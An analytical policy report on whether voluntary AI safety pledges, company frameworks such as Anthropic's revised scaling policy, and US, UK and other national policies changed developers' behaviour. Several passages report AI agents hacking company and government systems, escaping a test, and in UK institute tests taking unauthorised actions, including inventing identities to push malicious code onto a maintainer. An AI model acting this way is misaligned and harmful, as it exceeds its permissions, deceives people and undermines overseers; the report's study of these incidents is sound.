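Suppose that a group of signatories scored 40 percent before a pledge and 60 percent a year after it, while similar companies that did not sign rose from 30 to 45 percent. Of the signatories' 20-point improvement, 15 points would probably reflect changes across the whole industry and about 5 would be due to the pledge. Without the earlier scores and the comparison group, a final score of 60 percent would be consistent with the pledge having a large effect, a small one or none.

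The existing scores offer limited evidence on whether signing the commitments changed what companies did. All sixteen signatories reported what their models can do, but any company selling a product would probably have done that anyway. Far fewer kept the harder promises. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for every type of risk on the White House list, and only they had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government. The other fourteen had made the same promises, so signing was clearly not enough to produce these results, though it may have helped at Anthropic and OpenAI.

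The history of safety frameworks is just as ambiguous. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot have caused it. But fewer than half of the twelve frameworks existed at the start of 2025, weeks before the deadline, and that rush suggests the deadline had some effect. A European law was also on its way, though, and the institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the EU and the United States.

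Liu describes a new DeepSeek policy under which an ethics committee of at least seven members must approve the release of weights for the company's more capable models. DeepSeek had made no such commitment at Seoul, while Mistral had promised a framework there and did not publish one. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but DeepSeek's case shows that some developers will write such policies without having signed the pledge.

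Researchers could collect better data by using archived web pages to score each company every few months from early 2023, including developers that never signed the White House pledge. Companies joined the pledge in groups on three different dates. If rewards for reporting flaws tended to appear shortly after each group signed, the pledge probably contributed. If they appeared throughout the industry at about the same time, competition or the prospect of a law would be a better explanation.

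Public documents would still miss companies' private work. Dated budgets, staffing plans and test schedules would show whether a company had already decided on a safeguard before promising it, and an auditor with access to these records could check this without publishing them. Wang and colleagues recommend a simpler step, a public report six months after signing that lists what the company did for each commitment. The company could also identify which of those actions were new.

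California already requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework. As more governments do the same, signatories and non-signatories of the Seoul pledge will both have one, so researchers will no longer be able to learn about the pledge's effect by checking which companies have a framework. Later comparisons will have to use practices the law doesn't require.

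## What happened to company commitments when US policy changed direction?

If companies keep their safety promises partly because they expect a law, they should weaken the expensive ones when a law becomes less likely and offer new ones when it becomes more likely. The US government moved towards binding rules in 2023, away from them in 2025 and some of the way back in 2026, and these shifts provide a rough test of the theory. Companies behaved roughly as it predicts, but much else changed in the same months, so government policy may explain only part of what they did.

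### The reporting duty of October 2023

Three months after the first companies made their pledge at the White House, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but one section applied to companies. That section relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

According to AGORA's archived copy of the text, companies developing the largest models had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. These requirements applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as genomes.

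The order did not require companies to run any particular test or to hold back a model that failed one. Until the government had written guidance on testing, companies had to report only the tests they had chosen to run for dangers such as biological weapons.

Even so, the order made the pledge easier to check, because it gave officials a legal right to testing and security information that companies could otherwise withhold.

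Companies added to their promises while the order was in force. OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the month of the Seoul commitments. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Anthropic had published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, a month before the order but after the administration had announced that one was coming.

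### The retreat of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy. It required officials to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that obstructed that aim, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also called for a plan within 180 days.

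The result was the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for less red tape and for federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. However, the plan kept some of the safety work by assigning the AI Safety Institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons.

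Supporters of deregulation also failed twice that year to get Congress to override state AI laws. The Senate voted to remove such a measure from the president's tax bill (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). In early December the House majority leader said a defence bill "wasn't the best place" for another attempt, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

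Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal broadband money depend on a state's laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so companies still had to obey those laws unless a court struck them down. In terms of the economic models, the chance of a new federal law fell considerably during 2025, while the threat from the states and the EU remained.

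None of the sixteen companies withdrew from the 2023 pledge. This is weak evidence of commitment, because leaving a promise on a website takes no effort. We also do not know whether the companies did less to keep the pledge after the revocation, because Wang and colleagues' scores for the signatories stop at the end of 2024, three weeks before it.

Actions that placed a burden on the companies are better evidence. In May 2025, four months after the revocation, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for its most capable models, as its policy required. Anthropic (2026) describes them as aimed mainly at people with modest resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept working with the renamed testing centre, although no law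 required it.

The commitments did not collapse when the threat of federal rules receded. Anthropic considers the cost of those safeguards reasonable for the company. In the earlier worked example, even a small chance of a law is enough to support the cheaper levels of safety, and companies drop the expensive levels first as that chance falls.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The wording of some commitments changed in 2025. Three developers published frameworks that made their own safeguards depend in some way on what other developers did.

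Google DeepMind published an updated Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025. It describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if every developer with equally capable models adopts them. It adds that the company's own adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It does not specify how many others, or what the company would tell the public if it decided not to adopt them.

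Meta's framework, published a day earlier, has a similar effect because of how it defines its highest risk category. Meta promised to stop developing any model in that category, which covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe such as a biological attack. If a rival has already released a model that gives attackers the same help, Meta's model arguably would not uniquely enable the attack, and the promise to stop would not apply.

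OpenAI's version, from April 2025, is the most explicit. It lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

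If a small developer released an unfiltered model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, OpenAI could partly loosen its own filters, but only if it publicly explained the change. Google DeepMind could cite the release as a reason not to adopt a safeguard, and it has not promised to announce such a decision. Meta could conclude that its own equally capable model does not belong in the top risk category.

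The argument for such clauses is reasonable for some dangers but much weaker for others. If anyone can get the nerve agent recipe from one model, a second company's filters prevent little harm and may drive customers away. But a company whose AI agent breaks into other people's systems adds to the total damage, however many rivals have had the same problem. Even with the nerve agent, the careless developer might fix its model the next week, and the filters that other companies had removed would then be needed again.

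The clauses also give a careless developer little reason to be more careful. In the two-company game, a promise to be careful as long as the rival is careful works because the rival loses something when the promise lapses. But a developer that releases an unfiltered model probably does not mind if OpenAI loosens its filters too. The clauses mainly protect a company from being the only one held back by caution. If every developer has such a clause, the least careful developer can lower the standards of the rest, though OpenAI's condition that it remain more careful than the rival would slow the decline.

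### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to putting matching safeguards in place when a model reached a certain level of capability. If it could not, it was supposed to stop training or deploying more capable models until it could. These commitments had exceptions, including one from October 2024 that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them.

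Version 3.0 divides the safeguards into a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding measures are now on the industry list, and the promise to pause is gone. Anthropic did not mention that promise in its announcement, where it wrote of "more realistic unilateral commitments". *TIME* reported the same day that the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

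Anthropic gave three reasons for the restructuring.

- **Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available, and the results were ambiguous anyway.
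- **Governments had not acted.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade them to require safeguards from everyone. Instead, it found "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which policy favoured competitiveness and economic growth.
- **One company might be unable to meet the higher standards.** RAND, an American research organisation, has described a level of security that would stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights. RAND considers it impossible at present, and expects that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

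In place of the pause, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It will publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says these goals are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months it will publish a report on the risks of its models, with outside experts reviewing the report in certain circumstances. (Its models in February did not yet require such a review.)

The main defence of the change is that a pause by one careful company would not make the world safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead. The company would lose money and influence, and less careful developers would build the most advanced models. Anthropic had never fully defined the safeguards for its highest levels, so it could instead have defined them so loosely that it would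 always comply. That would have left the public less clear about the company's position than openly withdrawing the promise did. Anthropic says it rejected this option because it would undermine the policy's spirit.

Critics can reply that the promise was only going to matter once it became hard to keep, so giving it up at that point defeats its purpose. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, liked the emphasis on reporting but told *TIME* he was concerned that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that alerted people to it. This objection is strong, because a leading company halting its own training would have been such a moment.

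### Voluntary access to new models

In May 2026 the White House shelved a planned order on advanced AI. A draft had provided for government access to new models for 90 days before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, provides for up to 30 days, and companies decide whether to take part. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for new models. That clause does not bind Congress, but it gave companies reason to expect no licensing requirement from this president.

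The 30-day period ends when a company shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, not when it releases the model publicly. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave officials two days would still be within the terms.

Biden's order required written reports from every developer above a compute threshold. Trump's order lets officials examine the model itself, from which they could learn far more, but only if the company agrees. It also covers fewer dangers, because the director of the National Security Agency decides which models to include based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen would not be covered.

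Officials had 60 days to design the details with developers. They finished by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It did invite industry partners to a meeting about the framework, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News). The text was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The public therefore cannot tell which companies, if any, have used the framework.

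### What led to the September accord

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

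Midterm elections were due on 3 November, and voters were uneasy about AI. The Straits Times reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. Many communities also opposed new data centres, which the president supported.

Congress also began to look more active. By mid-September, Senate negotiators had a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Republican Senator John Kennedy tried and failed to advance a separate "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*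 (2026).

On 29 September, the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

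*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) explains that Warner used unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. He said that the bill gave the board too much power, that Congress should not legislate hastily, and that any federal standard also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

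The accord did not defeat Warner's bill. Cruz's reported reasons were unrelated to the accord, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that his own talks with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already stalled that morning. But the accord did give politicians something to cite when asked about regulation. When reporters raised the subject after the White House lunch, House Speaker Mike Johnson committed to no legislation and praised the industry's "robust internal controls".

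### The case for voluntary action, and the replies

The administration mainly argues that heavy regulation would slow American companies in a race with China. The June order attributes the country's lead to its talented industry and to the refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

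Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator who co-sponsored Warner's bill, replied that the executives' character was beside the point. He asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock market flotations in history would put safety ahead of the share price. His worry gained some support that day when The New York Times reported, as Basu notes, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

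Critics can also point to the industry's closeness to President Trump. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with him, according to The Straits Times. These donations are a reason to want terms that someone other than the signatories can enforce, though they do not show that the money bought a lighter policy.

The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing of models before deployment. Some industry leaders had also asked for rules, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. A company that would rather be careful has good reason to want a law, since it would also bind its rivals.

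### Did the change in policy cause the change in promises?

The table puts the main events in order.

| Date | Policy and other events | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | An executive order is in preparation | Anthropic publishes a framework with a promise to pause |
| October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks over the next seven months |
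| October 2024 | The order is still in force | Anthropic adds a clause that lets it lower safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the order; DeepSeek releases its R1 model | No company withdraws from the 2023 pledge |
| February to April 2025 | The new administration is preparing its plan | Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI publish clauses that depend on rivals |
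| May 2025 | No federal rules are in prospect | Anthropic switches on stricter safeguards |
| July to December 2025 | The AI Action Plan; the order against state laws | Several leading developers sign the EU's code of practice |
| February 2026 | Federal policy still favours competitiveness | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
| June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Use of the access scheme is unknown |
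| September 2026 | Hacking incidents, hostile polls and Senate bills | Six companies sign the accord |

Developers were worried about less careful rivals well before US policy changed, which makes it hard to attribute the rival clauses to the Trump administration. Anthropic wrote its version in October 2024, before the election and while Biden's order was in force. The first edition of its policy, in 2023, already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe.

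Google DeepMind and Meta published their clauses about two weeks after the revocation, which is very little time to rethink a framework. But they could have anticipated the revocation, because the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal Biden's order. The theory is generally difficult to test by dates because companies respond to the law they expect, and their expectations can change months before a president signs an order.

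Competition changed at the same time. DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, on the day Trump revoked the order. A company that weakened a promise that spring could have been reacting to either event or both.

Anthropic dropped the promise that could have slowed it down relative to its rivals, but promised more public reporting. That looks like the effect of competition, because a weaker threat of regulation alone should have reduced its reporting too. But California and the EU had begun to require safety frameworks from frontier developers, so legal pressure to disclose was growing even as a federal law became less likely. Anthropic's changes are therefore consistent with both competition and a weaker threat of federal regulation.

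Anthropic's account is the most direct evidence that policy mattered, since the company named the political climate as one of three causes. The account deserves some weight, but a company that has weakened a promise has an obvious interest in blaming the government. Anthropic did not list competition by name among the three reasons in its announcement, yet it was central to what Kaplan told *TIME*. The problem with the tests would have existed under any president. Even under a binding law, Anthropic would have been unsure whether its models had crossed the biological threshold, although its rivals would have faced the same rules while it found out.

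The events of September 2026 fit the theory better. Within a few weeks the threat of legislation grew, and six companies made a new joint safety promise to the White House. But the hacking incidents could have led to the accord even without pressure from the Senate, because they also frightened customers and embarrassed the president. The companies also gave up little by signing it.

The months after the accord will be more informative than the signing. Cruz said in September that any committee work on his bill would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that session ends without a bill, the threat from Congress will have receded around the accord's first deadlines, 31 December and 31 January. The theory predicts that the companies will meet the deadlines for easy, visible steps, such as naming an auditor,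 and do less on the controls outsiders cannot see.

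## What happens in countries that rely on guidance instead of binding rules?

Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, Canada and India have published AI policies and relied mainly on guidance, cooperation and older laws to make advanced models safe. Britain is the most informative case because it also built a state laboratory that can test these models. Its record shows how much a government can achieve with expertise but no power to give companies orders.

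### Britain's five principles

In March 2023 the UK's Conservative government published a white paper with five principles for AI: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The government left existing regulators to apply them. The privacy regulator deals with personal data and Ofcom with online content, but no regulator is responsible for AI as a whole.

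A bank that uses AI to turn down loan applicants has the same legal duties as one that uses a simpler statistical method. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made this general point to MPs and peers in February 2026, according to a transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Most of these laws apply only once somebody uses a system, and they mainly bind the user, not the developer. Regulators cannot test an AI system before release or stop a release they consider too dangerous, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). When a committee member asked Narayan which regulators could block a system in advance, his main example was the legal conditions for automated decisions about people. In most other areas, he said, regulators check compliance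 after release.

Narayan also told the committee that he had not seen a single analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. His department looks for particular harms and closes the regulatory gaps that allow them. For example, it found that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, and it asked Parliament for the power to include them. This method is quick, and it spares companies from rules about problems that may never arise. But it works best for harms that people are already suffering. With biological weapons, governments would want to find gaps in the safeguards before anyone is harmed.

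### The bill that keeps receding

The Labour government elected in July 2024 said it would soon consult on binding regulations for the companies developing the most powerful models and would establish the AI Safety Institute, the state's testing body, in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. No bill followed, and by February 2026 Narayan saw no reason to change the institute's legal status, though he said he would keep the question under review.

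The incidents of summer 2026 reopened the debate. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, sent Narayan a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Ten days later, the human rights committee called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, prior approval for some of them, bans on a few uses, and a single regulator able to impose penalties.

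Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In October ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In its formal reply to the human rights committee on 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Ten days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, which still has no timetable, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

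Companies have known for more than two years that a British law was possible, but they have had no date to prepare for. Each delay makes the bill less of a threat and so gives companies less reason to make voluntary efforts.

### What the institute gains without legal powers

The institute's access to unreleased models began as a promise at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the government hailed a deal to vet companies' models before release, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Before the 2024 election, the science committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to get some models for testing, as Computer Weekly noted.

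Access has since improved. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that the institute had received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Companies more likely gave access mainly because they found the tests useful than because of the threat of a British law, since the promised bill was being delayed at the time. The institute offers skilled testers and links to the security services, and a developer would rather hear about a weakness privately than read about it after release.

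The institute has also moved closer to national security. It changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*. The government announced at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Narayan, who was not yet a minister then, later said the new name reflected AI's growing importance for national security and probably helped attract certain kinds of talent. Officials with a national security background may find it easier to gain companies' trust on cyberattacks and weapons, but the change left discrimination to the existing regulators.

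The government learns things from these tests that it could not learn from published documents. In late July 2026 the institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents powered by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. One agent invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute found no resulting harm.

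The testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities. An ordinary customer could not have done this, so the result depended on cooperation that few outsiders get. As eWeek points out, the result is weaker evidence of how the models behave in normal use. The agents were able to reach real people because the tests also ran with internet access, so a state laboratory needs good containment as much as a company does.

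The institute's expertise has also given it influence over its own government. It wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. It also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham published the letter the next day and used it to justify a new policy. A government without such a body would have had to rely on the companies' own accounts or on outside researchers with less access.

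The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten the status of Britain's AI testing institute as a trusted, independent technical body. A company that expects a fine may well show testers as little as it can. But Britain could keep the institute as a laboratory and give another agency the right to demand access, though companies would then want to know how much information the two bodies share. The American nuclear industry separates these roles in a similar way, with operators speaking candidly to an industry body while a separate regulator licenses plants and imposes fines.

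### What the institute cannot compel

Parliament's most detailed criticism of the voluntary system is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The report praises the institute's work but points out that companies in a voluntary scheme can keep a new model to themselves until release, stay silent about incidents, and carry on when the state disagrees with them about safety.

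Suppose a developer sends the institute a new model on Monday and plans to release it on Friday. On Wednesday the testers find a way round the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. They can tell the company and brief ministers. The company may well delay the release, because it would look terrible if the warning leaked. But if it decides the risk is acceptable, neither the institute nor any British regulator has a general power to stop it. The company would also have broken no law by sending the model on Thursday, or by not sending it at all.

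Access can also be uneven. The three companies Narayan named scored highest for safety in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. He did not name Meta or xAI, although that alone does not show that they refused. A voluntary system works best with companies already willing to accept outside scrutiny, but a regulator would be most interested in the others.

The institute needs no permission to test an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download it, but by then the developer cannot take it back. The business committee notes that Chinese developers are producing a growing number of these models, and that most of the firms that develop the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction.

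The committee listed ten gaps in all. Others include no official definition of acceptable risk, weak controls on models that companies use internally before release, and insufficient protection for whistleblowers. The committee, whose members come from three parties, recommended legislation and a duty on developers to prevent harm.

Under the voluntary system, the institute depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to be gentle with them in public. This risk is harder to document. The institute did publish the embarrassing results of its July tests, which suggests it can be frank. But outsiders do not know what it left out, and a company that disliked a report could send the next model late.

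### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had already promised in September to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek an agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he gave the plan a name and some content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

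- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

On the third point, Burnham told MPs that the experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* by Byrne (2026), the chair of the business committee. That would be a large change from the present system, in which companies decide when to send a model and what to disclose about it. An expert inside a lab could see a model months before release, when it may already be writing code for its successor.

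So far, though, the government has only asked AI companies "to be transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. At the hearing, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about its use of AI, and asked whether the companies would accept the new principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene, but he did not say that any company had accepted the principles.

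The argument for an international agreement is fairly strong. If Britain alone imposed a long approval process, an American developer might release its model there a few months late without changing it. Common rules across the G20 would be much harder to avoid. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree, and any one member could weaken the text.

The timing is also awkward, because Burnham wants agreement at a summit in November 2027 but believes that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction. He conceded that governments might have to start on safeguards before then. Britain does not need the G20's permission to require incident reports from developers operating in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and other countries could copy such a law.

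The government has one relevant bill in progress. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those that fail to comply. The bill mainly covers the targets of attacks, and Burnham accepted that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, Business Quarter reported.

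### Japan and Singapore

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but they face no penalty if they refuse. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights, advise the companies involved and publish its findings. The prime minister leads an AI headquarters, made up of ministers, that sets the overall strategy.

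Companies with a lot to lose in Japan, such as telecoms firms that need licences and public contracts, have good reason to follow government guidance because they will not want a minister to criticise them by name. A foreign developer with a small Japanese business has less to fear. In January 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to curb sexualised images of real people made with its Grok chatbot, and X tightened its controls that month. But the request may have made little difference, because Ofcom, which can impose large fines, had opened an investigation into X in Britain.

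There is better evidence that Japan's approach affects disclosure. Japan has promoted the G7's Hiroshima code since 2023. About a third of the twenty organisations that answered the OECD's first questionnaire on the code were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. That is a large share for a country with no leading frontier developer. The government's interest probably persuaded some of these companies to take part, whether or not their answers were thorough.

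Singapore's government tries to make good practice easier instead of requiring it. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own systems against eleven principles, such as fairness and robustness. Each company runs the tests itself and decides whether to share the report. The toolkit sets no pass mark, and the government does not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias. Singapore later added tools for language models, and in a 2025 pilot it paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing firms.

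Tools of this kind show organisations how to test, so not knowing how is no longer an excuse for not testing. They are useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot summarises patients' notes correctly, but have much less effect on a frontier developer that already has capable testers and is in a hurry to release.

Singapore has been more ambitious abroad, proposing a UN convention on AI safety in 2026. A convention binds the states that ratify it, and they would normally have to pass their own laws before it affected companies. Britain's experience suggests that ratification can be slow. In 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. When Narayan gave evidence about 18 months later, no signatory had ratified it.

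### Australia, Canada and India

Australia and Canada both planned binding rules and then dropped them. In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models. On the same day, it issued a voluntary standard, also with ten guardrails, that companies could follow immediately.

The first nine were essentially the same in both documents. For the tenth, the mandatory version required companies to undergo an assessment and certify that they complied, while the voluntary one instead asked them to engage with the people their systems affect.

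In October 2025 the government replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance on six practices, and that December it abandoned its plan for a mandatory version. Its productivity adviser had recommended pausing work on the mandatory rules until the government had checked whether existing laws left gaps.

Canada introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023. Companies that sign it agree to assess risks, test their systems, watch for misuse and label AI-generated content. The government intended the code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

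The code stayed in place after the law it was meant to precede failed to pass, and organisations continued to join. By March 2025 it had 46 signatories, including BlackBerry, Telus and Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models. Many of the others use AI but don't build advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had not signed, though all four had made similar promises in the White House and Seoul pledges, so their absence doesn't show that they are less careful. But a Canadian official who wants to raise a problem with ChatGPT can't rely on the Canadian code, because OpenAI hasn't signed it.

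In March 2024, India's technology ministry advised companies to get government permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models, but it dropped the idea about two weeks later after the industry complained. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures and conclude that the country does not need a separate AI law for now. In February 2026, however, the government made labels compulsory on AI-generated images, audio and video. India therefore seems willing to impose binding rules where the harm is visible and immediate, much as Britain did with chatbots.

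| Country | Declared position | Main instrument | What companies do under it | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Existing regulators first; seek an international agreement | Five principles and the AI Security Institute | Three leading developers provide models before release | Promised a bill in 2024; no timetable by December 2026 |
| Japan | Promote AI through cooperation | AI Promotion Act, without penalties | Several large firms answer the OECD's questionnaire | From guidance alone to a law in 2025 |
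| Singapore | Encourage testing; seek a UN convention | AI Verify and related tools | Some organisations test their own systems | Added tools for generative AI |
| Australia | Rely on existing law | Guidance for AI Adoption | Many overestimate how well they follow good practice | Dropped mandatory guardrails in 2025 |
| Canada | Voluntary code, at first until a law passed | Code for generative AI | 46 organisations had signed by March 2025 | Bill lapsed in January 2025 |
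| India | No separate AI law for now | Guidelines of November 2025 | Must label AI-generated media; the rest is voluntary | Dropped a permission requirement in 2024 |

### Does guidance change more than silence would?

A declared position helps a government get access to AI models. A developer cannot give a model to a government that has nobody to test it. South Africa, which had no provisions on general-purpose AI, could not have learned what Britain did in July 2026, even from a developer eager to help.

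The effect on how carefully companies behave is much less clear. One of the few relevant figures comes from the Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey commissioned by the Australian government's National AI Centre. It found that 78 percent of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29 percent were, judging by the practices they reported. Australia's AI Ethics Principles were about five years old by then. Many managers had apparently learned from guidance what they should say about AI without their companies changing their practices.

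The survey covered businesses that use AI, not frontier developers, and it had no comparison group in a country without guidance. It is therefore unclear whether the figure would have been lower than 29 percent if the government had said nothing. Nobody appears to have measured the effect of guidance in any of these six countries. The numbers of Canadian signatories and of models sent to the British institute measure participation, not whether any model became safer as a result.

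Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem, because those with no position rarely have a leading developer to study. The largest companies also operate in many countries. If OpenAI improves its safeguards, the reason could be British testers, European law, a lawsuit in California or a large customer. Cohere signed Canada's code and published a safety framework, but it had also promised one at the Seoul summit.

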